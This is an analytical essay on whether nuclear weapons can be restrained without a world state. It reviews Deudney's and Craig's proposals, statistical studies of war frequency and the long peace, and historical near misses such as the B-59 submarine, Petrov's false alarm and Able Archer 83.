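Deudney agrees with Craig that nuclear weapons and anarchy cannot safely coexist, but he opposes a world state. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own subjects. If the point of government is to keep people alive, a world state that could kill them with impunity would be a poor solution. He also thinks such a state is unnecessary. Ordinary states need armies and strong central command partly because they have foreign enemies. A world government would have none, so its founders could deny it those powers.

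In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), Deudney compares states before the nuclear age to billiard balls, which could survive collisions, and nuclear-age states to eggs. He wants to build an egg carton instead of a bigger ball, and he calls this alternative "negarchy," an order in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules.

In practice, governments would first count all the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill a high school basketball gymnasium, and stop making more. They would then dismantle every deployed weapon. Each member would keep the means to rebuild some weapons at hardened, heavily defended sites. These sites would be alike in every country, and the other members could monitor them. More than one authority would have to approve any use. National leaders who broke the rules would face criminal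 charges, and laboratories would open their weapons research to outsiders. Members would keep the right to withdraw. Deudney also suggests that those responsible for nuclear weapons might occasionally gather to watch one explode from as close as is safe.

He offers the storage sites as his answer to the Joint Chiefs. A 99 percent guarantee against cheating may be enough if the victim can rearm when the guarantee fails. The cheat then gains a head start but no lasting monopoly. In ordinary times, leaders also have much longer to think before anyone can launch a weapon.

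In a crisis, two rivals who each suspected the other of reassembling weapons would both have reason to hurry, because whichever finished first might attack before the other was ready. Submarines and mobile missiles are supposed to remove this mutual fear. Deudney's hardened sites would help only if they could survive such an attack, and the right to withdraw would make it easier to start a race to rearm.

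### Who would be in charge

The United States plainly would not disarm under a regime that Russian and Chinese officials dominated, so Craig sees no reason to expect Russia or China to disarm under one that Americans dominated. He thinks Deudney's scheme would amount to such an American regime. In a 2012 paper with John Ikenberry, Deudney hoped for the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision," with American power behind it, and Craig argues that no other country has the means to build such an order. Moscow and Beijing would see a Pax Americana, as Stalin did in 1946.

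If Russia and China stayed out, the liberal members would have to keep their own nuclear weapons and a strong military command to face them, much as they do now. The members could wait for both countries to become liberal, but that might never happen, and Deudney says the danger is urgent. Craig's other possibility is for the United States to build enough nuclear superiority to force its rivals to join. That would risk the war it was meant to prevent, and success would produce an American world state.

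The objection is strong against the 2012 paper. It is weaker against the later plan, which relies on identical sites and mutual monitoring and does not put any one country in charge. That plan still needs the nuclear states to join. Deudney suggests that non-nuclear states could begin without them, starting with education and ceremonies, but those steps would leave every warhead in place.

He can point to one leader of a nuclear superpower who accepted much of his diagnosis, Mikhail Gorbachev. In the 1980s Gorbachev called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and for a much stronger United Nations, and Ronald Reagan was ready to negotiate. So the Soviet government, though not liberal, did not always treat deep disarmament as an American trap. The two sides reached major agreements, but both kept large arsenals and neither accepted an authority above itself.

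Craig's own proposal is open to the same objection as Deudney's. He wants the great powers to agree on a world state before a nuclear war, through a compromise that isn't limited to liberal governments. He admits that tyranny is a serious danger but would rather look for ways to prevent it than adopt a looser arrangement that he thinks cannot work. A full monopoly would protect each country from its former rivals but leave it defenseless if those rivals gained control of the monopoly. Craig does not explain how a compromise would prevent this.

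### Refuted or only postponed

According to Deudney, many advocates of world government from 1945 to about 1960 expected a nuclear war very soon unless the world was reorganized. They were wrong about the timing. The decades since 1945 without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a danger that immediate, but weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1 percent or less.

Craig and Deudney predict war without giving a date, so no finite period of peace can refute their theory, which also makes it less informative. Deudney expects either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy, and for eighty years the world has had neither. He can describe arms control as the beginning of an exit, though he also says that its achievements have been unraveling since about 2000. Evidence against him would have to be something like a long decline in both arsenals and rivalry that did not reverse and happened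 without a central authority.

The case for drastic change also now relies more on how bad a war would be. In the 1980s scientists calculated that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, so an attacker's own people might starve even if the victim never fired back. Deudney counts this in favor of replacing the present system. The same finding also helps deterrence, because it gives a government that believes it another reason not to attack.

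Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that because a nuclear war could permanently end advanced civilization, nobody should accept the uncertainty of deterrence. He cites an American war game about Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. The players were already at war, so the result doesn't measure how often such a war would start. Lewis-Jones recommends better relations among the great powers and a shared security arrangement. If permanent loss is the standard, a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would also count.

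Deudney used to expect that a nuclear attack would shock governments into major reform. He is now less confident, and thinks it might instead begin a long period of more arms racing and nuclear attacks.

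## War statistics and the effect of nuclear weapons

Craig expects a nuclear war sooner or later, while Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made war between great powers very unlikely. The history of war can help decide between them only if the decades since 1945 were too peaceful for luck to explain, and if nuclear weapons caused that peace. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. They count wars over centuries to test the first, and compare pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons to test the second. Both kinds of study concern the long peace, and provide only indirect evidence about the non-use of nuclear weapons.

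### How surprising an 81-year gap is

Suppose great-power wars start at random and at a constant average rate, so that a war is no more likely after fifty years of peace than after five. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If such wars come once every T years on average, the chance of none for t years is e^(−t/T). If the average is one war every 40 years, the chance of none in 81 years is about 13 percent, which is unremarkable. If it is one every 20 years, the chance is about 2 percent, and luck is a poor explanation.

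The rate before 1945 depends on which wars one counts. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in the Crimea, in Italy in 1859, in the Austro-Prussian, Franco-Prussian and Russo-Japanese wars, and in two world wars. That is seven wars in 130 years, or about one every 19 years. Counting only the world wars gives one every 65 years, and at that rate an 81-year gap has about a 29 percent chance. The long peace is therefore unusual only if one also counts the smaller great-power wars.

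American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. If China counts as a great power at that time, the peace has lasted only 73 years. At an average of one war every 20 years, a gap that long would occur between 2 and 3 percent of the time.

The 81-year gap since the last great-power war may be evidence that such wars have become less frequent, even though luck could easily have produced it. Suppose someone thinks the rate after 1945 is equally likely to have stayed at one war every 40 years or fallen to one every 80. An 81-year gap has a 13 percent chance at the higher rate and a 36 percent chance at the lower one, so that person should now think the probability that the rate fell is about 73 percent. This is far from proof, and even the lower rate would not be very reassuring.

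### Two centuries of large wars

In the 1940s the scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin by a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a power law, in which most events are small and a few are enormous. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the power law with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimeters tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A line of these people would have long runs of tiny ones between the giants. Decades without a huge war could likewise be a chance run of smaller wars.

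Clauset tested Richardson's model on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 deaths, as about a quarter did. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, about one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, about one every 12.8 years.

To test whether luck could explain the difference, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the year each war began but drawing its size at random from the whole list. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the postwar one. He calculated that large wars would have to keep occurring at the slower postwar rate for roughly another century before the change became statistically significant. *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018),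 the University of Colorado Boulder's summary of his original 2018 paper, gives a range of 100 to 140 years.

The 62 percent is the chance of a peaceful stretch anywhere in the two centuries. That figure is right for a quiet period chosen after looking at the whole record, but the nuclear explanation concerns a fixed period, the years after the bomb arrived in 1945. If large wars had continued at their pre-1940 rate, about ten would have begun in the next 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer would have been about 6 percent. This comparison slightly favors the nuclear explanation, because the earlier rate includes the exceptionally violent years from 1914 to 1939.

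Clauset's data also cover more than the long peace among the great powers, because they include large wars between small states that no great power joined. He acknowledges that the European powers may have become more peaceful while wars grew more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. His results therefore limit how much more peaceful the whole world can have become, but the few states that own nuclear weapons could still have changed a great deal.

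Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties. Their list includes civil wars and mass killings by dictatorships. Old death tolls are unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million. They therefore repeated the analysis with random values between the lowest and highest estimates, and again with some conflicts removed. Their estimate of how heavily deaths are concentrated in the largest conflicts barely changed.

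Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. If such conflicts start at random, about half of all sixty-year periods would pass without one. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend since 1500 in how often large conflicts began. They concluded that the data are not evidence for or against a lasting change.

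When the political scientist Bear Braumoeller researched *Only the Dead* (2019), he hoped to find that war was declining. He told 80,000 Hours that the number of wars tends to rise simply because the number of countries does. He therefore divided the number of times that states used force against each other by the number of pairs of states that were in a position to fight. He compared this rate before and after many dates, and shuffled the data thousands of times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

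Braumoeller found that the rate drifted upward for most of two centuries, then fell by more than half at the end of the Cold War. Some versions of his test also show a smaller drop around the Cuban missile crisis. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals can hardly explain the larger drop, because each could destroy the other both before and after the Cold War ended. As with Clauset's data, though, most of the states in Braumoeller's data never had nuclear weapons.

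He also found no decline in the tendency of wars to grow. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 percent chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War. With 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 percent chance that battle deaths in one of them will exceed 1 percent of the world's population. These estimates assume that wars still grow as they did before nuclear weapons, which Waltz and Jervis denied.

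### Signs of a change around 1950

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also analyzed 95 wars from the Correlates of War project but came to a different conclusion. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the very largest wars, whereas this paper modeled the sizes of all 95 and looked for the year that best divides the series into two periods with different patterns. The most likely year was 1950, after which wars tended to kill fewer soldiers.

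The estimated date of the break depends on the method. In an earlier analysis for the University of Oslo, Hjort used only the 51 largest wars and found the break in February 1965, during the Vietnam War. His estimates imply that before that date, a war with 7,061 battle deaths had about a 35 percent chance of growing to ten times that size, compared with about 12 percent afterward. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time, but Hjort had picked the date because the difference was clearest there. When he used a test that does not fix the date in advance, the figure rose to 6 percent.

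In *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found changes in the nineteenth century and around 1910 and 1950. If the pattern of war has shifted several times, then Richardson's constant rate is wrong, and we cannot assume the latest shift is permanent.

In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel attribute part of the disagreement to the Correlates of War data. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the project counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Its list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. Leaving those wars out makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and any later decline in war harder to see.

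Spagat and colleagues used another dataset, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, 82 wars should have begun in the next 61 years, but only 49 did. The probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. For wars that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median size, the probability of as few as occurred is a little above 3 in 100.

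The evidence for a decline is weaker for the biggest wars, which matter most here. Ten wars up to 1950 killed more than 100,000 soldiers in action, and four did so afterward, which is almost the same rate per year. Spagat and colleagues point out that a real decline could easily go undetected with so few wars, but there may also have been no decline.

Deterrence between nuclear powers cannot directly explain a fall in small and medium-sized wars, many of them between opponents without nuclear weapons. Spagat and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the Korean War, from which the superpowers learned that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very risky and that they could keep a war limited. They cite United Nations peacekeeping and the end of colonial rule as later causes. Nuclear weapons may have contributed to what the superpowers learned in Korea, since that war came close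 to going nuclear.

### Pairs of nuclear states

To isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, political scientists treat each pair of states in each year as one observation and test whether war was rarer when both states were nuclear-armed. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that the odds of war were much lower when both states had nuclear weapons, but that war and lesser clashes were more likely when only one did.

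Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, noted that previous work implied two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference.

A ratio as large as 2.7 million is a reason for caution about the data. If no pair of nuclear states in a dataset ever fought a war, the usual statistical model's estimate of their risk can fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. A single war between nuclear states would make the ratio finite. The obvious candidate is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, but estimates of the Pakistani dead vary widely and the conflict is close to the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths for counting as a war. Braumoeller recalled that the Correlates of War project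 once put the Falklands War at about 980 deaths, drew much criticism, and now puts it at 1,000.

From 1949 to 2000, there were a little over 600 pair-years of nuclear-armed states, where a pair-year is one pair observed for one year. Suppose that similar pairs without nuclear weapons go to war once in 1,000 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, the expected number of wars among the nuclear pairs would be about 0.6, and the chance of none would be about 53 percent. The nuclear pairs fought no wars if Kargil is excluded, and their rate of war was slightly higher than average if it is included. Neither result would be surprising if nuclear weapons had no effect.

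The rate in this example is invented, and a higher one would make zero wars more surprising. But many of the 600 pair-years carry little information, because they cover pairs such as Britain and France that were not going to fight each other anyway. The others are not independent, because a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have drawn in Britain and France and filled several rows of the dataset at once. Studies of nuclear crises have the same problem. Kroenig found that states with larger arsenals are more likely to win crises, but *Survivability not superiority* reports that this result was no longer statistically significant once the uncertainty was calculated correctly.

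*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* criticizes Bell and Miller for pooling every pair of states in the world in one analysis. This can amount to comparing India and Pakistan with Paraguay and Myanmar, which have no quarrel and no easy way to reach each other. When it handles such differences in other ways, the paper finds a robust deterrent effect. The result therefore depends heavily on which pairs a researcher treats as comparable.

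Another approach is to compare a pair of states with its own past. India and Pakistan fought three wars in the 51 years before their 1998 nuclear tests, in 1947, 1965 and 1971. At that rate, they would have fought between one and two in the 28 years since, and they have fought at Kargil and, briefly, in May 2025. They do not seem to fight much less often than before, but the later conflicts were smaller than the wars of 1965 and 1971. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale conflict between them since 1998.

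Scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons caused the Kargil War, limited it or did neither. *Conditional restraint* argues that the war is not a case of nuclear deterrence, while War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the idea that the bomb encouraged Pakistan to start it. The coding of this one war can change the statistical result.

States with dangerous enemies want nuclear weapons most, so nuclear states could have more conflicts than others even if the weapons prevented some. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to correct for this in 2009 by modeling the decision to build the bomb along with conflict. They found that nuclear weapons increased a state's diplomatic influence but had little effect on whether it fought.

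Trager, in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, instead compares pairs of nuclear states with one another. In his model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This fits the stability-instability paradox, which holds that stable nuclear deterrence makes conventional war more likely.

Recent work has not settled whether nuclear weapons prevented war. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used 75 years of data and found that higher military spending had no effect on conflict in the short run and slightly reduced it in the long run. That modestly supports deterrence in general, but spending is a poor proxy for nuclear weapons. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram presents a formal model in which the risk of accidental nuclear escalation may oblige a state to keep larger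 conventional forces. If so, nuclear weapons and conventional strength rise together, so it is harder to tell which prevented a war.

### Other explanations for the same peace

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons had been essentially irrelevant to the postwar peace. In his view, the victors of 1945 were fairly content with the world they had, and they all remembered the Second World War, so another war on that scale was frightening enough without nuclear weapons. He compared a repeat of that war to jumping from a fifth-floor window, and nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor one. The higher fall is worse, but hardly anyone who enjoys life would choose either.

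Europeans' memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. Mueller thinks opposition to war peaked between the two wars, and he attributes the second to Hitler. Braumoeller replied that antiwar feeling was not much protection if a single leader could undo its effect. Conventional war also differs from nuclear war in that a leader who starts it can hope to win quickly, as Germany did against France in 1940, and so may not expect a catastrophe.

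Several other explanations work best for countries that were already friendly. Democracy may explain why France and Germany stopped fighting, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union never started. The superpowers traded too little for commerce to have restrained them. The evidence that trade prevents war in general is also weak. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined a study of economic ties and military disputes, using wars as the outcome instead of disputes, and found no effect. Braumoeller's preferred cause, international orders such as the Western liberal one, has the same limit, because he thinks orders keep peace among their members but make war between rival orders more likely.

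A norm against conquest could in principle restrain enemies as well as friends. But governments renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, eleven years before the Second World War began, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a nuclear power can still ignore the norm.

Waltz credited the peace to bipolarity as well as nuclear weapons, and that explanation applies directly to the superpowers. Bipolarity ended around 1991, and the great powers have stayed at peace for the 35 years since. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because if wars occurred on average once every 40 years, 35 years would pass without one about 42 percent of the time. The large drop in conflict that Braumoeller found is harder to reconcile with it, because the drop came just as bipolarity ended.

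The main remaining explanations for the peace between the superpowers are nuclear weapons, bipolarity, contentment with the postwar settlement, and luck. Statistics cannot separate them, because there was no Cold War without nuclear weapons to use as a comparison.

One world and a handful of nuclear rivalries are enough to support the claim that catastrophic weapons can be restrained without a world state. By the usual 5 percent standard, an 81-year gap rules out a constant rate higher than one great-power war every 27 years. Showing that the restraint is reliable would require distinguishing a rate of one war in 40 years from one in 400. At one in 40, the chance of going 162 years without a great-power war, twice the current gap, would still be almost 2 percent.

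## Crises, accidents and false alarms in the historical record

Lists of wars leave out the occasions when a nuclear war could have started and did not. Archives, memoirs and interviews have revealed dozens of these near misses, along with accidents that could have set off a bomb. The argument from nuclear restraint assumes that repeatable causes have kept nuclear weapons out of use. Near misses are a good test of this assumption, because witnesses can sometimes say what prevented war.

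### The submarine near Cuba

In October 1962 the US Navy was blockading Cuba, where the Soviet Union had secretly installed nuclear missiles. On 27 October American ships found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that signal a submarine to surface. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reports that Washington had told Moscow about these signals but nobody told the submarine commanders. B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have begun.

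The submariners' own accounts are less clear-cut than the popular story, repeated in Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019), that three officers voted on whether to fire and only Vasily Arkhipov said no. Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept unit, remembered the captain, Savitsky, shouting that they would "blast them now" even though they would all die. In Orlov's account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, calmed down and surfaced.

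According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above it, shining searchlights and firing cannon past it. Savitsky took this for an attack, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below at once because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signaling and called Savitsky back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

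Much of this version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who was commanding a different submarine at the time. Arkhipov saw what happened on the tower, but in his only known public talk, in 1997, he avoided the question of nuclear use and left out his own part. The number of nuclear torpedoes is also uncertain. Lewis and colleagues give three per submarine, while the Archive gives one, which matches a Soviet planning report from that September.

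The launch rules make Arkhipov's presence look fortunate. According to Lewis and colleagues, on the other three submarines the captain and political officer could together authorize a launch, but B-59 needed the agreement of three senior officers. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the brigade and could presumably have sailed on another boat. There was also no lock to stop Savitsky. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet weapons did not yet have blocking devices, and that crews had custody of naval torpedoes when most other warheads were still in central storage.

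### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missile attacks, showed a Soviet nuclear strike. Someone had left a training tape in the system. Officers compared the display with data from early-warning radars and found that the attack was not real. Senator Charles Percy, who was in the headquarters, recalled that "panic broke out" for what must have been about six minutes.

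NORAD tightened its rules on evidence, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off another false alarm. Lewis and colleagues describe how Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that 220 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected them. Lewis and colleagues date these calls to 1980 in one passage but connect them with the 1979 alarm in another. In both years a check against separate sensors worked as designed, though only minutes before the president might have had to decide how to respond.

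In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel covering someone else's shift at a satellite warning center, saw a report of five American missiles. He doubted that a real first strike would be so small, and he had no visual confirmation of the launches. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellite had probably picked up reflected sunlight. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?* (2015) quotes the nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, who called the incident "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war."

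Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes that doubtful. Had Petrov confirmed the alarm, several steps would have remained:

1. Command centers would evaluate the alarm, and the General Staff would validate it.
2. A duty officer would set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command." This would switch on the system for transmitting launch orders but would launch nothing.
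4. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders could then order a launch or decide against it.

Since no missiles were coming, nothing would have exploded at step 4. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning alone and rejected it as the main option, partly because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack. So another officer's mistake would probably not have started a war. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because a launch on warning was technically possible and documents on Soviet accidents are almost nonexistent, so Podvig has to rely largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

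### Able Archer

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack and thought one might begin under cover of an exercise. That autumn NATO flew 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence, moved commanders to wartime headquarters and practiced new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. When the exercise ended, Soviet officials stopped speculating about an attack.

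It is unclear whether there was a real danger of war. General Andrian Danilevich of the Soviet General Staff said that nobody there believed a strike was imminent. However, British defense intelligence staff wrote in 1984 that the Russians seemed to have reacted "in an unprecedented way," and the records of the Soviet leadership remain closed. Some scholars suspect that Soviet intelligence officers removed alarming information before it reached Moscow, in which case a failure of reporting may have helped keep the peace.

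NATO's caution also helped. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, had misgivings about holding such a realistic drill, and the planners removed Reagan from the exercise. The CIA's former chief historian gave more credit to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, who told the West that Soviet fears were genuine.

### The bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs of almost four megatons each broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage. The other bomb's parachute failed, and it broke apart on impact. Arms Control Wonk reports that five of its six safety devices failed. Parker Jones, a weapons safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, disputed that count in a 1969 memo. He thought the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and that a single low-voltage switch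 had prevented a catastrophe.

The failures of five of the bomb's six safety devices were not independent. Some of the devices were meant to detect a deliberate drop by the crew, and a plane breaking up in flight can reproduce several stages of such a drop at once. The devices therefore gave less protection than their number suggests. An explosion would have been a disaster for North Carolina but probably would not have started a war. Podvig thinks that most accidental detonations would not lead to nuclear escalation.

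### Ukraine and South Asia

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has used nuclear threats to keep NATO out of the war and limit Western military aid. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, lists a claimed heightened alert, the transfer of tactical weapons to Belarus, nuclear exercises and a new doctrine that lowers the threshold for nuclear use. These were deliberate signals, unlike the confusion aboard B-59, and they do not show that Russian leaders came close to ordering an attack.

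Other governments have to guess what President Putin would be willing to risk. Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service reportedly told the CIA's director that it "was not going to happen," and French intelligence thought the cost would be too "monstrous" for Moscow. Anyone who now says that Putin would never use a nuclear weapon because the consequences would be too severe is using the same reasoning. It may be right this time, since the consequences would be much worse than those of the invasion.

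India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. One of the air bases India struck, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistani officials indicated that the country's nuclear command body would meet, but the defense minister then denied that a meeting was planned. The fighting stopped the same day. President Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India said the two militaries had arranged it directly. No public evidence shows that either side prepared nuclear weapons for use, but it is too early to expect much evidence.

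The Kargil War of 1999 is a reason to wait for more evidence before concluding that nuclear weapons can be restrained without a world state. During the war, President Clinton asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, whether he knew that his military was preparing its nuclear arsenal. Sharif later said he had known nothing about it.

### What the Chatham House report counted

*Too Close for Comfort*, a report by Lewis and colleagues for the London research institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which, in their judgment, someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They left out weapons accidents such as Goldsboro, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they attributed more to deliberate hedging than to error. They concluded that inadvertent use had been more likely than was widely assumed, and that individuals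 had "saved the day" on several occasions, often by disobeying their instructions.

The list supports the conclusion that leaders and machines make dangerous mistakes, but it is less useful for judging how close those mistakes came to war, because "near use" covers very different events. In 1973, during a war with Egypt and Syria, Israel's defense minister Moshe Dayan asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. A prime minister rejecting a proposal is much further from disaster than a captain calling for a torpedo. The list also leaves out the alarms that crews dealt with routinely, so nobody can tell from it whether the 13 serious cases are a large or small share of the total.

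Secrecy distorts the count in the other direction. None of the 13 cases comes from China, North Korea or France, which could mean that their forces are unusually safe or that they publish less. Lewis and colleagues warn against thinking worse of the United States and Britain for releasing more information. Personnel also have reasons to keep quiet. Chatham House notes elsewhere that harsh punishment can lead them to hide mistakes. The B-59 commanders did not mention the nuclear torpedo in the report they drafted in December 1962, and the story did not become public until 1995.

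### Sagan's test of two theories

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have "normal accidents", in which parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and a fault spreads faster than people can respond. High reliability theorists disagreed after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They thought an organization could run a dangerous technology almost without serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, provided backups, trained people constantly and learned from mistakes.

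In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested these theories on the history of American nuclear forces. He found so many unreported or neglected near misses that he judged Perrow's theory the better guide, although the absence of any accidental war or unintended nuclear explosion had seemed to favor high reliability theory.

On the same day as the B-59 incident, an American U-2 spy plane got lost over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters chased it, and two American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home. Because of the alert, the F-102s were carrying nuclear missiles instead of conventional ones. Sagan concluded that the only control left over those missiles was "the discipline of the individual pilots."

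Backups can also create new dangers. In the 1960s, B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs circled near the American radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviets had attacked it. In 1968 one of these planes crashed near the base. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the plane, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

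High reliability theorists can answer that none of Sagan's near misses led to a nuclear explosion. Perrow's theory also predicts that accidents will happen, but not how often. If the worst accidents happened once in a thousand years, he could be right about their causes while governments kept trusting their safeguards for a very long time.

### Luck or good safeguards

In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, Pelopidas (2020) defines nuclear luck as an outcome that control practices did not produce. He wanted a definition precise enough for research, since "luck" often just means a happy result that nobody expected. Under his definition, it is luck if an explosion fails to happen because equipment broke or somebody ignored the rules, but not if a safeguard worked as planned. CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a summary of his research project for the European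 Union, reports his conclusion that the world has avoided unwanted nuclear explosions partly through luck in this sense.

By that standard, the comparison of sensors at NORAD was control and the blocked stairway on B-59 was luck. Petrov's case is harder to classify because it depends on what his job was. If he was supposed to pass the alarm on, he prevented trouble by breaking the rules, as Lewis and colleagues believe. If he was supposed to assess it, he was doing his job.

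Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and rejected the claim that luck had saved the world. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to catastrophe. On this view, Petrov and Arkhipov were typical of the people governments put in charge of nuclear weapons.

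Part of this disagreement is about the word "luck." Pelopidas counts an officer's wise disobedience as luck, while Tertrais counts it as prudence. Tertrais's version gives more reason for confidence if most officers would have done the same. But leaders can be cautious about using the weapons without being cautious about getting into a crisis. Kennedy chose to confront the Soviet Union over Cuba, and Stigler (2016) recalls in *The Danger of False Peril* that he put the chance of war at "between one in three and even."

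Officials' confidence is weak evidence for either side. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* quotes a former US Air Force chief of staff who considered the chance of an unauthorized missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine." Two former defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, attributed much of the record to luck. Chyba cites a study of almost 1,900 national security officials from NATO and partner countries. When they were completely certain a statement was true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

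### How to tell fragility from resilience

A near miss can be evidence either that a system almost failed or that it had enough protection. Suppose four barriers stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each independently fails one time in ten. Then one false alarm in 10,000 would lead to a launch. If a crisis made each barrier fail half the time, one in 16 would. A safeguard's performance in calm periods is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform during the Cuban missile crisis.

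How far each alarm got also matters. If each barrier stops nine in ten alarms, then for every alarm that passed three barriers, there should be about nine that the third barrier stopped and ninety that the second stopped. A record with many early stops and hardly any late ones would be good evidence of resilience. Governments could compile a record of where each alarm stopped, but the published lists mostly contain the dramatic cases.

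Avoiding war did not always depend on one person's restraint, since later checks could still stop a false alarm. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had a telephone code for warning that a Soviet attack was imminent. In November 1962, after his arrest, his British and American contacts in Moscow both received the signal. The British officer guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and told nobody. The American reported the signal, and his superiors made further checks, which ended with the Soviets expelling an American diplomat.

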